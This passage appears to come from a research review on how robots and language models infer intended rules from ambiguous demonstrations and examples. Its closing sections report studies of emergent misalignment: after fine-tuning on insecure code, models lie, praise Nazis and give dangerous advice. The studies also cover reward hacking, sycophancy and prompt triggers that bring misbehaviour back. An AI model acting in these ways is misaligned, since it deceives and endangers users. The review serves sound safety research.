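The right response depends on the robot's job. If it is working with someone, it can stop and ask whenever the best β is below a threshold for every set of weights. If a person occasionally pushes it during a task, it can ignore a push that no set of weights explains well. It can also plan using its whole belief, so a poorly explained demonstration hardly changes its behaviour.

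Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who moved a real robot arm by hand. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's body, confidence was low for every hypothesis, as it should have been.

The method failed when the arm's route stayed the same but the person started in a different position. Some people's paths then avoided both their bodies and the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Other people took the shortest path around their bodies and ignored the laptop. As with the walkers and the lawn, different people provided evidence that one person's habits couldn't, so the robot was less confident in the laptop explanation when it used all 12 demonstrations, though it still favored it.

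Low confidence can also mean that the designer and the person define a feature differently. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table over the whole path, so the best movement by that measure was to drop straight to the table and stay there. Most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot had low confidence about what they wanted after one demonstration, but it inferred the right answer from all 12 together.

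In a further study, 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it worked. The robot compared each push with the gentlest push that would have changed the features in its model in the same way. If the person's push was much less efficient, the robot treated it as probably meant to correct something else. This made no reliable difference when people were correcting a feature in the model. When they were correcting something outside it, the robot's final behaviour was closer to what they wanted, and they reported fewer unwanted changes. They didn't rate the robot as better at understanding how they wanted the task done, which is unsurprising because it still couldn't identify what they were trying to correct.

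### Teaching the robot a new feature

A robot that detects it is missing a feature can ask a person to teach that feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), people do this with short movements called feature traces. To teach "over the laptop", a person puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until she is happy with the distance. She repeats this in different directions and from different heights. She doesn't have to give any numbers, because the method only requires that the feature get weaker along each trace.

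Every pair of positions in a trace is then a training example. A neural network gives each position *s* a value φ(*s*), and the probability that *s* has more of the feature than *s*′ is

e^φ(*s*) / (e^φ(*s*) + e^φ(*s*′))

Training adjusts the network so that earlier positions tend to get higher values than later ones, and so that all traces share about the same starting value and about the same ending value. Traces in the experiments averaged 31 positions, which gives 465 pairs each, so ten traces provide about 4,650 comparisons. The robot then adds the new feature to its list and uses the correction it couldn't explain before to work out how much weight to give the feature.

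An expert could teach the table and laptop features well with four traces each. A more complicated feature, which discouraged the robot from passing between two objects, needed more traces, and ten captured only its general shape. The researchers then removed one feature at a time from the robot's list and compared their method with deep IRL, which trains a neural network to learn the reward directly from demonstrations. When their method received as many traces as deep IRL received demonstrations, up to ten, the rewards built on the taught feature were always closer to the true rewards than deep IRL's were, even though a demonstration contained about twice as many positions as a trace.

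Twelve newcomers to the method also taught features, using a mouse and a simulated arm because of the pandemic. When the robot was missing only one feature, their teaching still led to better rewards than deep IRL, which learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. When they had to teach every feature, the advantage disappeared. The mouse made the traces harder to give, but all 12 had technical backgrounds, so the results could be better or worse with ordinary users and a real arm.

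This method has some of the problem it is meant to solve. The network struggled to learn from the positions and orientations of the robot's parts together because they were misleadingly correlated, so the researchers gave it only one or the other, which meant that someone still had to decide which information was relevant. The robot also asks for a new feature only when its confidence is low. If a person's path happens to avoid both the laptop and her body, the robot may be wrongly confident and never ask.

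The study also did not test whether people can identify the feature by themselves, because the researchers told them what to teach. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a person may not know how to show something as abstract as comfort.

### Pointing out the cup

A robot might learn to pick up a cup from demonstrations in which a bowl is always 10 cm to the cup's left. "Go to the cup" fits every demonstration, but so does "go 10 cm to the right of the bowl", and so does any weighted average of the two. If the bowl later moves 20 cm and the cup stays put, a robot that weights the two rules equally will reach 10 cm off target. Another thousand demonstrations with the same arrangement wouldn't help it tell the rules apart.

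Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, ask the demonstrator to point out what matters. She sticks small printed markers, whose positions a camera can track, on the important objects, and says things like "pick up the cup" while she guides the robot. CIVIL then trains the robot in two phases:

1. Existing vision software finds the marked and named objects, and CIVIL blacks out everything else in the pictures. A neural network summarises each picture as a short list of numbers. Some of them have to match the positions of the markers, and the rest can represent anything that helps predict the demonstrator's actions, such as whether a light is on.
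2. A second network sees the full pictures and learns to produce the same numbers that the first got from the blacked-out ones. The robot uses this second network when it works alone, so it no longer needs markers or speech.

The software also edits the markers out of the training pictures, since otherwise the robot could learn to look for the markers themselves.

In one simulated task, the robot learned to pick up a red block from demonstrations with the block on the left or right of the table. After 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always picked it up from the middle too, while five other methods, including plain behavioural cloning, did so less than 20% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours CIVIL because it also trained on pictures of randomly arranged scenes labelled with the block's position, so the middle of the table may not have been entirely new to it.

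Tests on a real robot arm deliberately included misleading cues. For example, a tomato can was always present when the demonstrator stirred vegetables, and a sauce bottle when she scooped meat. The training sets had 10 or 20 demonstrations. Across four tasks, CIVIL did better than a method that conditions on language and one that focuses on the relevant objects. The object-focused method succeeded less than 15% of the time, partly because its software often lost track of objects once the robot touched them.

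The user study is a better test of whether pointing things out is worth the effort. Ten people each spent five minutes teaching a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine by demonstration alone, and another five using markers and speech as well. They gave about 11 demonstrations the first way and nine the second. Dai and colleagues then trained each method on seven minutes of the pooled data (15 demonstrations for behavioural cloning and 13 for CIVIL). CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of tests and cloning in about 40%.

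Each figure comes from nine arrangements tested three times, so the comparison is roughly 21 successes out of 27 against 11 out of 27. That is a large difference for a small test, but the pooled data can't show how much results vary between teachers. Eight of the ten participants had used robots before, which may have helped them know what to mark.

### A program that explains the demonstration

Zandonati and colleagues' system, Rational Inverse Reasoning, learns a task from demonstrations alone. A vision-language model proposes short programs that could explain what the demonstrator did, and planning software helps to score them. One program might put all the utensils in a pot upright, in order of size. In a new kitchen, the same program finds the utensils there, and the planner works out new movements.

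To score programs, the system first rejects any whose goals or constraints the demonstration didn't meet. It then uses the planner to find other ways to meet the same goals. A detour counts as evidence that the demonstrator wanted something along the way only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been better.

The last part of the score uses a base rate, as in the refund example. Suppose that only 5% of the easy ways to put a mug on a coaster happen to keep it upright throughout. If the demonstrator kept it upright, a program that requires this makes the demonstration 20 times as likely as one that doesn't. If nearly every easy movement keeps the mug upright, the requirement barely raises that likelihood. The newcomer at the till had to know how often staff would check a receipt anyway, but the planner can estimate the base rate by generating many movements and counting how many keep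 the mug upright. The scores then go back to the model with notes on what failed, and the model proposes better programs for the next round.

The researchers tested the system on 35 simulated tasks that involved moving shapes around a table. Some required counting or conditions, such as moving the circles only if there was a triangle. The table gives the share of new scenes in which the resulting behaviour was correct.

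| | Spatial tasks, 1 demonstration | Spatial tasks, 3 demonstrations | Tasks with added logic, 3 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planner scoring | 30% | 59% | 24% |
| Vision-language model alone | 19% | 22% | 14% |

Two more demonstrations helped a lot when the scoring was used, but very little without it. The model alone seems to have relied mainly on its prior beliefs about what people want rather than on the extra demonstrations.

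On a real arm with four long sorting and tidying tasks, the system found the right program in 75% of trials after one demonstration, while the versions without scoring never did. Its plans met the demonstrator's goals in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Removing the scoring cut the 57% to 10%. Oddly, without scoring, the model did better if it didn't get the detailed reconstruction of the scene. Zandonati and colleagues think it had been fitting its programs to details of that particular scene, which is the same copying error in code.

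These percentages measure whether the plan was right. The physical robot did worse because it sometimes missed or dropped objects. The system can only pick up, move and put down objects, so it can't yet learn a task like stirring. It also assumes that detours have a purpose, so a demonstrator with an odd habit could mislead it.

### What the remedies ask of people

| Method | What people provide besides demonstrations | What else it depends on |
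|---|---|---|
| de Haan and colleagues, trial runs | A score for each run | A safe place to fail, and features that arrive separately |
| de Haan and colleagues, questions | The right action in selected situations | An expert who is available, and features that arrive separately |
| Bobu and colleagues, 2020 | An answer, if the robot stops to ask | A missing feature that doesn't resemble a known one |
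| Bobu and colleagues, 2022 | Four or more short movements for each missing feature | A person who knows which feature is missing and how to show it |
| Dai and colleagues | Markers and spoken descriptions | A person who names everything that matters |
| Zandonati and colleagues | Nothing | A model that proposes the right program, and a planner |

Other methods rely on signals that are easier to collect. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the demonstrator was looking. *Masked IRL* (2025) needs only an instruction in ordinary language. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the instruction and marks which parts of the robot's situation are relevant, and training then discourages the learned reward from depending on the other parts.

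Markers seem to offer the most benefit for the least effort when a task has a few important objects. People in the CIVIL study attached them in under 15 seconds, and the robot learned more from slightly fewer demonstrations. But if a person forgets to point out something important, the robot may learn to ignore it. For example, if she marks the cup but forgets the coffee machine, CIVIL blacks out the machine in training. Dai and colleagues suggest that the robot could remind people during the lesson.

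Rational Inverse Reasoning is easier for the demonstrator, but it can only choose among programs that its model has proposed. In the real-arm tests, it found the right program for the same three tasks out of four whether it had one demonstration or three. This would happen if the model never proposed the right program for the fourth. When none of the proposed programs is good, the system still uses the best one. It could use an estimate like Bobu and colleagues' β to decide when to stop and ask, and Zandonati and colleagues propose using the system's uncertainty to make the lessons interactive.

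## Language models given examples that fit two rules

A robot that has only seen the cup beside the bowl can't tell whether it should go to the cup or to a spot 10 cm from the bowl. The examples in a language model's prompt can be ambiguous in the same way. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts in which two features predicted the right answer equally well. They then tested which feature the models relied on, using items where the two features predicted opposite answers.

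In one prompt, every example was either a positive film review labeled "1" or a negative restaurant review labeled "0". The label could stand for the reviewer's opinion or for the subject. A positive restaurant review distinguishes the two rules, because it should get a "1" if the label stands for opinion and a "0" if it stands for subject.

### Sentiment or punctuation

The texts came from five public datasets covering four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) and restaurant reviews (Yelp), judging whether online comments are toxic (CivilComments), deciding whether one sentence follows from another, known as entailment (MultiNLI), and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). Si and colleagues paired the feature each dataset was made for with competing features, such as length, capital letters or the final punctuation mark.

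Each prompt had 16 examples in random order, eight for each label, and no instructions. For each pair of features, the researchers tried three sets of examples and 1,200 test items. Their measure for a feature *h* was simple:

*h*-accuracy = test items where the model's answer matches *h* / all test items

The two features give different labels for every test item, and there are only two labels, so their accuracies always add up to 100%. Si and colleagues call a large gap between the two accuracies a feature bias.

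The tests, run in January 2023, used two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Davinci was trained only to predict text, while text-davinci-002 was also trained to follow instructions. The table gives the share of answers that matched the main feature.

| Main feature | Competing feature | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Full stop or exclamation mark | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| Sentiment | Film or restaurant | 56.1% | 92.4% |
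| Toxicity | Length of comment | 36.6% | 45.9% |
| Entailment | Genre of text | 11.5% | 65.9% |
| Entailment | Words shared by both sentences | 30.5% | 60.8% |
| Answer to the question | Question word ("is" or "do") | 39.8% | 79.7% |

Davinci and text-davinci-002 both almost ignored punctuation when sentiment was available. On the sentence pairs and the questions, davinci mostly used the shallower feature and text-davinci-002 mostly used the intended one. Si and colleagues suggest that training on instructions had exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks. The two models also differed in their original training data, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

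A score near 50% is harder to interpret. The test items were balanced, so a model that answered "1" every time would score exactly 50%. The toxicity results could therefore mean that the models had no preference between the features or had learned neither rule.

### Telling the model which rule you mean

Si and colleagues then tried four ways of steering the models towards a chosen feature. They replaced "0" and "1" with meaningful labels such as "short" and "long", put an instruction at the top of the prompt, or added a stock explanation to each example ("The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1"). They also tried replacing half of the examples with ones in which the two features disagreed and the label followed the chosen feature.

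The next table shows how often text-davinci-002 followed the chosen feature when the competing one was sentiment.

| Chosen feature | No help | Half the examples changed | Meaningful labels | Instruction | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | 7.6% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% |
| Length of review | 1.4% | 23.9% | 72.3% | 18.9% | 57.4% |
| Capitalised words | 1.6% | 43.8% | 12.8% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
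| Final punctuation | 0.9% | 2.0% | 3.4% | about 15% | 49.5% |

Almost every method got the model to use the subject of the review, but very few got it to use punctuation. Explanations are only an apparent exception, since 49.5% is what guessing would produce. They may have stopped the model from using sentiment without getting it to use punctuation.

The "half the examples changed" column is the most surprising, because eight examples contradicted the sentiment rule. If a learner thinks that one label in ten is a mistake, each of those examples multiplies the odds of the punctuation rule by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and all eight multiply them by about 43 million. To end up at 2%, the learner would have to start with odds of about one in two billion. More likely, the punctuation rule was barely in the model's hypothesis space. Si and colleagues similarly suggest that in-context learning may work partly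 by recognising a familiar task rather than by learning a new one from the examples.

Across all the datasets, changing half the examples raised text-davinci-002's use of the competing features by 21 percentage points on average. Instructions and meaningful labels each raised it by 24 points, and explanations by 34, so a few words about the task had at least as much effect as better examples. For davinci, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, an instruction lowered its use of those features by 2 points.

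### What newer models do

Both GPT-3 models were superseded long ago, and no one appears to have published a repeat of the full test on models from 2025 or 2026, though several recent studies cover parts of it.

The closest study is *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, lists of two numbers with one number picked out. The answer was 2 for [2, 5] and 4 for [4, 3], so both "pick the even number" and "pick the first number" fit. On new lists, the model picked the even number 0% of the time. The researchers then reversed the second list to [3, 4] and kept 4 as the answer, which ruled out "pick the first number". With this change, the model picked the even number 94% of the time.

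"First" fits the original examples just as well as "even" does, although they count the 0% as failure. If the model made a mistake, it was choosing "first" so consistently. Some of the model's attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in the text, produce output that translates into words describing the task, such as "first" or "starting". With the ambiguous examples, the heads for "first" were more active and those for "even" were less active. This suggests that the model represented both rules to some degree and that one had more influence on the answer.

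More examples don't necessarily help a model tell which rule is meant. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested two Qwen models, the larger with 235 billion weights, on tasks such as naming the person associated with a company. The test questions were the same whether the examples in the prompt identified the relationship or left it ambiguous. Accuracy was higher with the identifying examples, and the gap generally grew as more examples were given. Similarly, in the till case, another refund from the same worker at the same till doesn't help show which rule is meant.

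Stronger models can also settle on one rule too quickly. *CogGym* (2026) compares models with people on published psychology experiments. In one, people saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 and judged whether the same hidden program was likely to produce 41. Only two of 11 people thought so, while three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, said yes without hedging in all ten runs each, because all the numbers were odd. People seemed to give some weight to another pattern, numbers in the teens and thirties. The researchers picked this item because models and people disagreed strongly about it, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

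### Copying the nearest example

A model may also copy the answer from the example that looks most like the new case, without inferring a rule. In preliminary tests for *CME-SpectrumBench* (2026), a benchmark on physics data, models sometimes repeated the examples' answers instead of working out their own.

Copying and following a rule often give the same answer, which makes them hard to tell apart. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, designed a task in which they don't. Each prompt defines four endings for made-up words, for instance "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It then gives three examples:

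- one small gib is "gib-il-um"
- many small voks are "vok-il-nak"
- one big zud is "zud-or-um"

The model has to name many big wugs. Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", and copying the nearest example that contains "big" gives "wug-or-um". Unlike the film reviews, this prompt has only one correct answer, "wug-or-nak". The example ends in "-um" only because it names one zud, so a model that copies the ending has kept an incidental detail.

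The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two words:

P(copy) = *p*(copied word) / (*p*(copied word) + *p*(correct word))

Of 17 models, six had a P(copy) of at least 0.70, eight were at 0.30 or below, and three were in between. Size didn't explain the split. Pythia-12B copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, combined the definitions.

They also tested versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in training. For each version, they blocked one part of the prompt and measured how far the balance between the two words moved. Early in training, blocking the "-um" in the nearest example had the larger effect. At some point between 336 and 630 billion tokens (pieces of text), blocking the word "many" began to have the larger effect. The model didn't beat chance at choosing among the four possible endings until about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it couldn't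 write the right word unaided until about 3.6 trillion. A model can therefore use the right part of the prompt well before it can choose or write the correct word. For the same reason, reducing a small model's attention to the nearest ending didn't lead it to produce the correct word.

### A failed call in the record

Copying is especially unhelpful when the example is a mistake. An AI agent that uses software tools normally keeps a record of each command, or call, and any error message. A failed call is there to show the model what to avoid, but Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that small models became more likely to repeat it.

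Gumaan tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights. For each test item, the model chose among four possible calls, one of which would fail. Its probability of choosing that call was 0.06 before the failure was in the record and 0.54 afterwards. When the models instead wrote without set options, always taking the most probable next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure was in the record, and never before.

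The models might have misunderstood the error message, or they might have been copying the text in front of them. To tell which, Gumaan also tried a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without revealing whether it had worked. Comparing this version with no record measures the effect of the call's wording, and comparing it with the error message measures the effect of learning that the call failed. The wording accounted for 83% of the total change. In a second set of tests, on repairing programs, error messages made the models slightly less likely to repeat the faulty code, but seeing the code had a much larger effect in the opposite direction.

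This helps explain which remedies worked. Telling the model not to repeat the call didn't help, perhaps because the call was still there to copy. Deleting the failed attempt led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats as the usual record, because it put the model back in the situation that had produced the mistake. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

These models are much smaller than those that run most serious agents, and the effect of the wording shrank as the models got larger. Gumaan also made the failing calls by slightly changing correct ones, so that every model could be tested on the same items. Models might repeat their own mistakes more or less often than these.

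### An example about Pushkin

Examples can change an answer even when they have nothing to do with the question. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Russian company Yandex, describes an awkwardly worded Russian question that literally means roughly "How long do crows lay eggs for?" Whoever wrote it meant to ask how long the eggs take to hatch.

With no examples, the model replied that a crow lays four to six eggs. When the prompt began with the year of the poet Pushkin's birth as an example, the model gave the breeding season. With two short examples, it gave the intended answer, 18 to 19 days. None of the examples contained information about crows. The Pushkin example may have led the model to answer with a date, though the report doesn't test that explanation.

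The effect is clearer in a second case. Asked how old the writer Lermontov was, the model said 26 and added his dates. After an example giving Pushkin's year of birth, it answered "1814", the year Lermontov was born. After an example giving Pushkin's dates of birth and death, it gave both of Lermontov's. When the examples had no dates, it gave the right age. For living people, it gave ages regardless of the examples.

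Yandex traces these errors to machine-written questions and answers in the training data that repeatedly attached dates to people's ages. Rewriting that material with more variety removed both effects in the cases tested. The report gives only a handful of cases, and the model hadn't yet been trained as an assistant, so chatbots may be less prone to these errors. Still, one example was enough for the model to treat "answer with a year" as the rule, even though the question asked for an age.

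### Noticing without asking

A person who wasn't sure which rule an example showed could ask, but Si and colleagues' experiment didn't allow for clarifying questions, because it recorded only whether "0" or "1" was more probable. Other research suggests that many models wouldn't have generated a clarifying question even if the experiment had allowed it.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for instance, depends on which film the person means. When they asked GPT-4.1 whether each question was ambiguous, it correctly identified 75.5% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply asked it the questions, it requested clarification for 0.3% of the ambiguous ones.

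That gap is large, but the 75.5% figure overstates how well the model spotted ambiguity, since it also called 52% of the clear questions ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, but it asked on 5.4% of the clear ones. Adding relevant passages to the prompt generally made the models ask even less. Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people find helpful. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

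The study tested ambiguous questions rather than ambiguous demonstrations, and most of its models are now old. Answering without asking is also sometimes reasonable, if one meaning is much more likely or a wrong guess does little harm. Still, a model that picks one version of *Annie* without saying so could do the same when demonstrations fit two rules.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations and asks the person about them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same test to choose better questions. A feature that never varies would seem deliberate by this test, so the robot might not ask about a coincidence present in every demonstration.

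Models can also test their own guesses when they are allowed to propose examples. In a classic puzzle, the player sees 2, 4, 6 and proposes other sets of three numbers to discover the hidden rule. Someone who suspects "even numbers" learns more from trying 1, 2, 3 than from trying 8, 10, 12, which would fit many other rules too. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 models on a version with words, and those that tried to disprove their own guesses did best. Failed attempts more often involved rules about the surface of the words than about their meaning. In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), success on a number version ranged from 6% to 78%, and recent models that reason at length did much better. So some of the newer models may be good at resolving ambiguity when they are told to look for it.

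### Three sentences and polite

Suppose a shop manager wants a model to write notices for customers and puts three examples in the prompt.

| Situation | Notice |
|---|---|
| Stocktaking on Monday | We are closed on Monday for stocktaking. We open again on Tuesday at nine. Thank you for your patience. |
| Card machine broken | Our card machine is not working today. You can pay in cash at either till. We are sorry for the trouble. |
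| Lift out of service | The lift is out of service this week. Staff can bring items down to you. Thank you for your understanding. |

Every notice in the examples is polite and has three sentences. At least nine rules fit these examples. The manager might want exactly three sentences, at most three or at least three, or might not care about length. Each of those four rules could come with or without a requirement to be polite, which makes eight. The ninth rule is that a notice should give the problem, the solution and a courtesy in one sentence each, which would make the length a side effect of the content.

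The manager could add a polite notice of a different length to show that length can vary. The table shows what one such notice would rule out, assuming the examples always follow the rule.

| Possible rule | After a polite one-sentence notice | After a polite five-sentence notice |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three sentences | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| At most three | Still possible | Ruled out |
| At least three | Ruled out | Still possible |
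| Problem, solution and courtesy, one sentence each | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Any length | Still possible | Still possible |

Either notice shows that three sentences aren't required. The five-sentence one is probably more useful, because a shop is more likely to set a maximum length than a minimum. Stating that "Notices can be any length" rules out every possible limit, which no single example can do.

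Showing by example that the length does matter is harder. Suppose the prior probability that notices must have exactly three sentences is 0.2, and that 40% of notices would have three even without such a rule. The three examples raise the probability to 0.80, and a fourth like them would raise it only to 0.91. A fourth example would be stronger evidence if three sentences seemed unnatural for its content. A reader might wonder, for instance, why a notice for a wet floor was written as "The floor is wet. The wet part is by the freezers. Please take care." If only 5% of such notices would have three sentences without the rule, the probability rises to 0.99. Writing "Every notice must have exactly three sentences" is easier and leaves no doubt. "Follow the style of the examples" would not resolve the question, because length may or may not be part of the style.

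An instruction that is clear enough for a careful reader may not be enough for a model. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) found that models can pick up length as a shortcut from the examples in a prompt. A plain instruction got text-davinci-002 to sort reviews by length only 19% of the time. After telling the model that any length is fine, the manager can check by asking for a notice about a wet floor. If the model still writes three sentences, it may still be copying the length of the examples.

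## Fine-tuning on examples that carry an unwanted trait

If the shop manager fine-tuned a model on thousands of polite three-sentence notices, the three-sentence habit could turn up in anything the model wrote. The notices wouldn't show which trait the manager meant to teach, and deleting the three-sentence ones would leave nothing to train on.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, created a simple version of this problem. They took short maths questions, rewrote the correct answers in Spanish and in capital letters, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on them. The model then used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions too. The researchers wanted the model to write in capitals but still answer in English, without changing the training answers.

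### Insecure code, with and without a reason

Sometimes the examples only imply the unwanted trait. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied insecure code without a warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts this result. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to worse behaviour elsewhere. They usually test for it by asking the model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and having another model judge the answers.

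Betley and colleagues also trained models on a version in which the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The assistant in these examples still wrote insecure code, but the trained models showed no broad misalignment on the standard questions. The apparent reason for an answer therefore changes what a model learns from it. If an assistant slips a security hole into a user's code without telling them, malice is a good explanation, and a malicious assistant would behave badly elsewhere too. If the user asked for the hole, the assistant was only being helpful. Tan and colleagues found that models trained on the educational version still wrote insecure code about as often as the others, so the stated reason mainly limited how far the bad behaviour spread.

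Malice may not fully explain emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues also produced it by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, while popular tastes had no such effect. They suggest that the model somehow infers ill intent from the odd tastes. Any marked departure from how an assistant normally talks may also weaken its other habits.

### Asking for the trait you don't want

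Inoculation prompting uses this effect on purpose. Two groups described it in October 2025, Tan and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, whose papers share a main title. It has four steps:

1. Write a short instruction that requests the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
2. Add the instruction to every training example and leave the answers alone.
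3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

The instruction labels the trait as incidental. Similarly, if a new shop worker watches a training video and reads in a note that the right-hand till was broken that day, they know that a colleague's use of the left-hand one isn't evidence of a rule.

After fine-tuning with the Spanish instruction, GPT-4.1 almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. After fine-tuning with an instruction to capitalise, it almost never used capitals but still often answered in Spanish. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 2,000 examples. The table gives the share of its answers that showed one trait without the other when the test prompt asked it to be concise.

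| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

No training answer had either of these combinations, so the instruction alone determined which half of the examples the model kept. The result is sensitive to wording, though, and the 75% fell to 35% when the test prompt didn't ask for concise answers.

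Tan and colleagues then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" against emergent misalignment. It substantially reduced misaligned answers after training on insecure code, odd tastes and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring). The models still showed the narrow behaviour they had trained on, including writing insecure code.

### When ambiance predicts a good review

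Wichers and colleagues tested whether a model could learn a useful skill from flawed examples without picking up the flaw. One of their tests used an incidental feature much like the dashboard light that misled the driving program. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each review came with tags listing the topics it covered. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4, and all the others scored 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this pattern, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

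The inoculation prompts described the false pattern, for example "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The best of the six prompts recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. Prompts that named food or shoe size instead did much worse, so using different prompts in training and testing isn't enough.

Their other three tests involved bad behaviour.

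| Task and model | Flaw in the examples | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, Qwen 2 7B | Every solution worked only for the one test shown | With two of four instructions, the model solved more problems than before training |
| Greatest common divisors, Gemma 2B | The assistant always agreed with the user, who was always right | Most instructions saying the user was right reduced agreement with wrong answers, usually at a small cost in accuracy |
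| Replies to Reddit posts, Qwen 2 7B | The replies were persuasive but abusive | Four of five instructions reduced abuse more than a safety instruction added only at test time |

The programming result is the most impressive because the model improved even though every solution it trained on cheated. It could still learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions from them. The method can be fragile, though. In the maths case, the instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

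### Less left to learn

Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the training answers more probable. If the instruction has already made Spanish probable, the Spanish leaves little error to correct, and most of the change goes into producing capitals. Tan and colleagues describe the trait as less surprising. Wichers and colleagues express the idea as a rough formula:

level after training = level before + *k* × (level in the examples − level with the instruction)

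The levels before and after training are measured without the instruction. The last term is how strongly the untrained model shows the trait when given the instruction. *k* is the share of the change that remains once the instruction is removed, and it was close to 1 in the 32 cases checked. Suppose, on a scale of 0 to 100, the untrained model shows a trait at level 5, the examples show it at 90, and *k* is 1.

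| Level the instruction brings out before training | Change from training | Level afterwards, without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (neutral instruction) | +85 | 90 |
| 30 | +60 | 65 |
| 80 | +10 | 15 |

The formula predicts that an instruction works better the more strongly it brings out the trait before training. Wichers and colleagues found that the two were correlated, at 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both the maths task and a programming test with another model, Mixtral. The Qwen programming model was an exception, because none of the instructions made it cheat before training, but they still helped. This was a base model, which hadn't learned to follow instructions. It may have learned to do so early in fine-tuning and only then begun to respond to the inoculation prompt, but the experiment doesn't show whether that happened.

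Tan and colleagues have stronger evidence that the instruction must predict the trait. They first taught Qwen to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob", then trained it further on German answers. When the prompt in this second round was "You are a helpful assistant", the model started speaking German as Bob too. When the prompt was "You are Alice", the model still spoke Spanish as Bob. Without the first round, the Alice prompt did not stop German from spreading, so it worked only when the model had already learned to speak German as Alice. In a version with Spanish and capital letters, the Bob prompt worked well but the Alice prompt worked only partly.

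Tan and colleagues also studied how a model can pick up a fondness for owls by training on lists of numbers written by an owl-loving model. Telling the model to hate owls prevented this, but telling it to love birds did not. This is harder to explain if an instruction has to bring out the trait to work, because the instruction to hate owls should then have worked less well. They suspect that the word "owl" mattered more than the meaning of the instruction.

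Another possible explanation is that the model does learn the trait but ties it to the instruction. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke argued in February 2026 that any fixed training prompt has some of this effect. That can't explain the whole result, since irrelevant instructions such as "Do not write any code in C#" did much worse in Wichers and colleagues' tests. But a model could both learn less of the trait and tie what it does learn to the prompt.

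### Calling the trait back

If the model has tied the trait to the instruction, similar prompts should bring it back. Tan and colleagues tested models trained on educational insecure code with a system prompt about teaching a cybersecurity class. The models then gave misaligned answers to a small share of unrelated questions, while the model without that training showed no misalignment under the same prompt. This is better evidence than a test with the "evil assistant" instruction, because a model that follows instructions might act evil when told to without having learned anything new.

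Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness on three datasets. Harmless prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt triggered misalignment, and so did prompts that meant the opposite. The problem was smaller, but still present, when the model had written the training answers itself or when the answers included reasoning.

Adding good examples can also leave the unwanted trait in place for prompts that resemble the bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. Under 0.4% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string. In another mixture, recipes contained poison only if they contained fish. The resulting model applied the link with fish outside recipes. It gave no misaligned answers to a user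 who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

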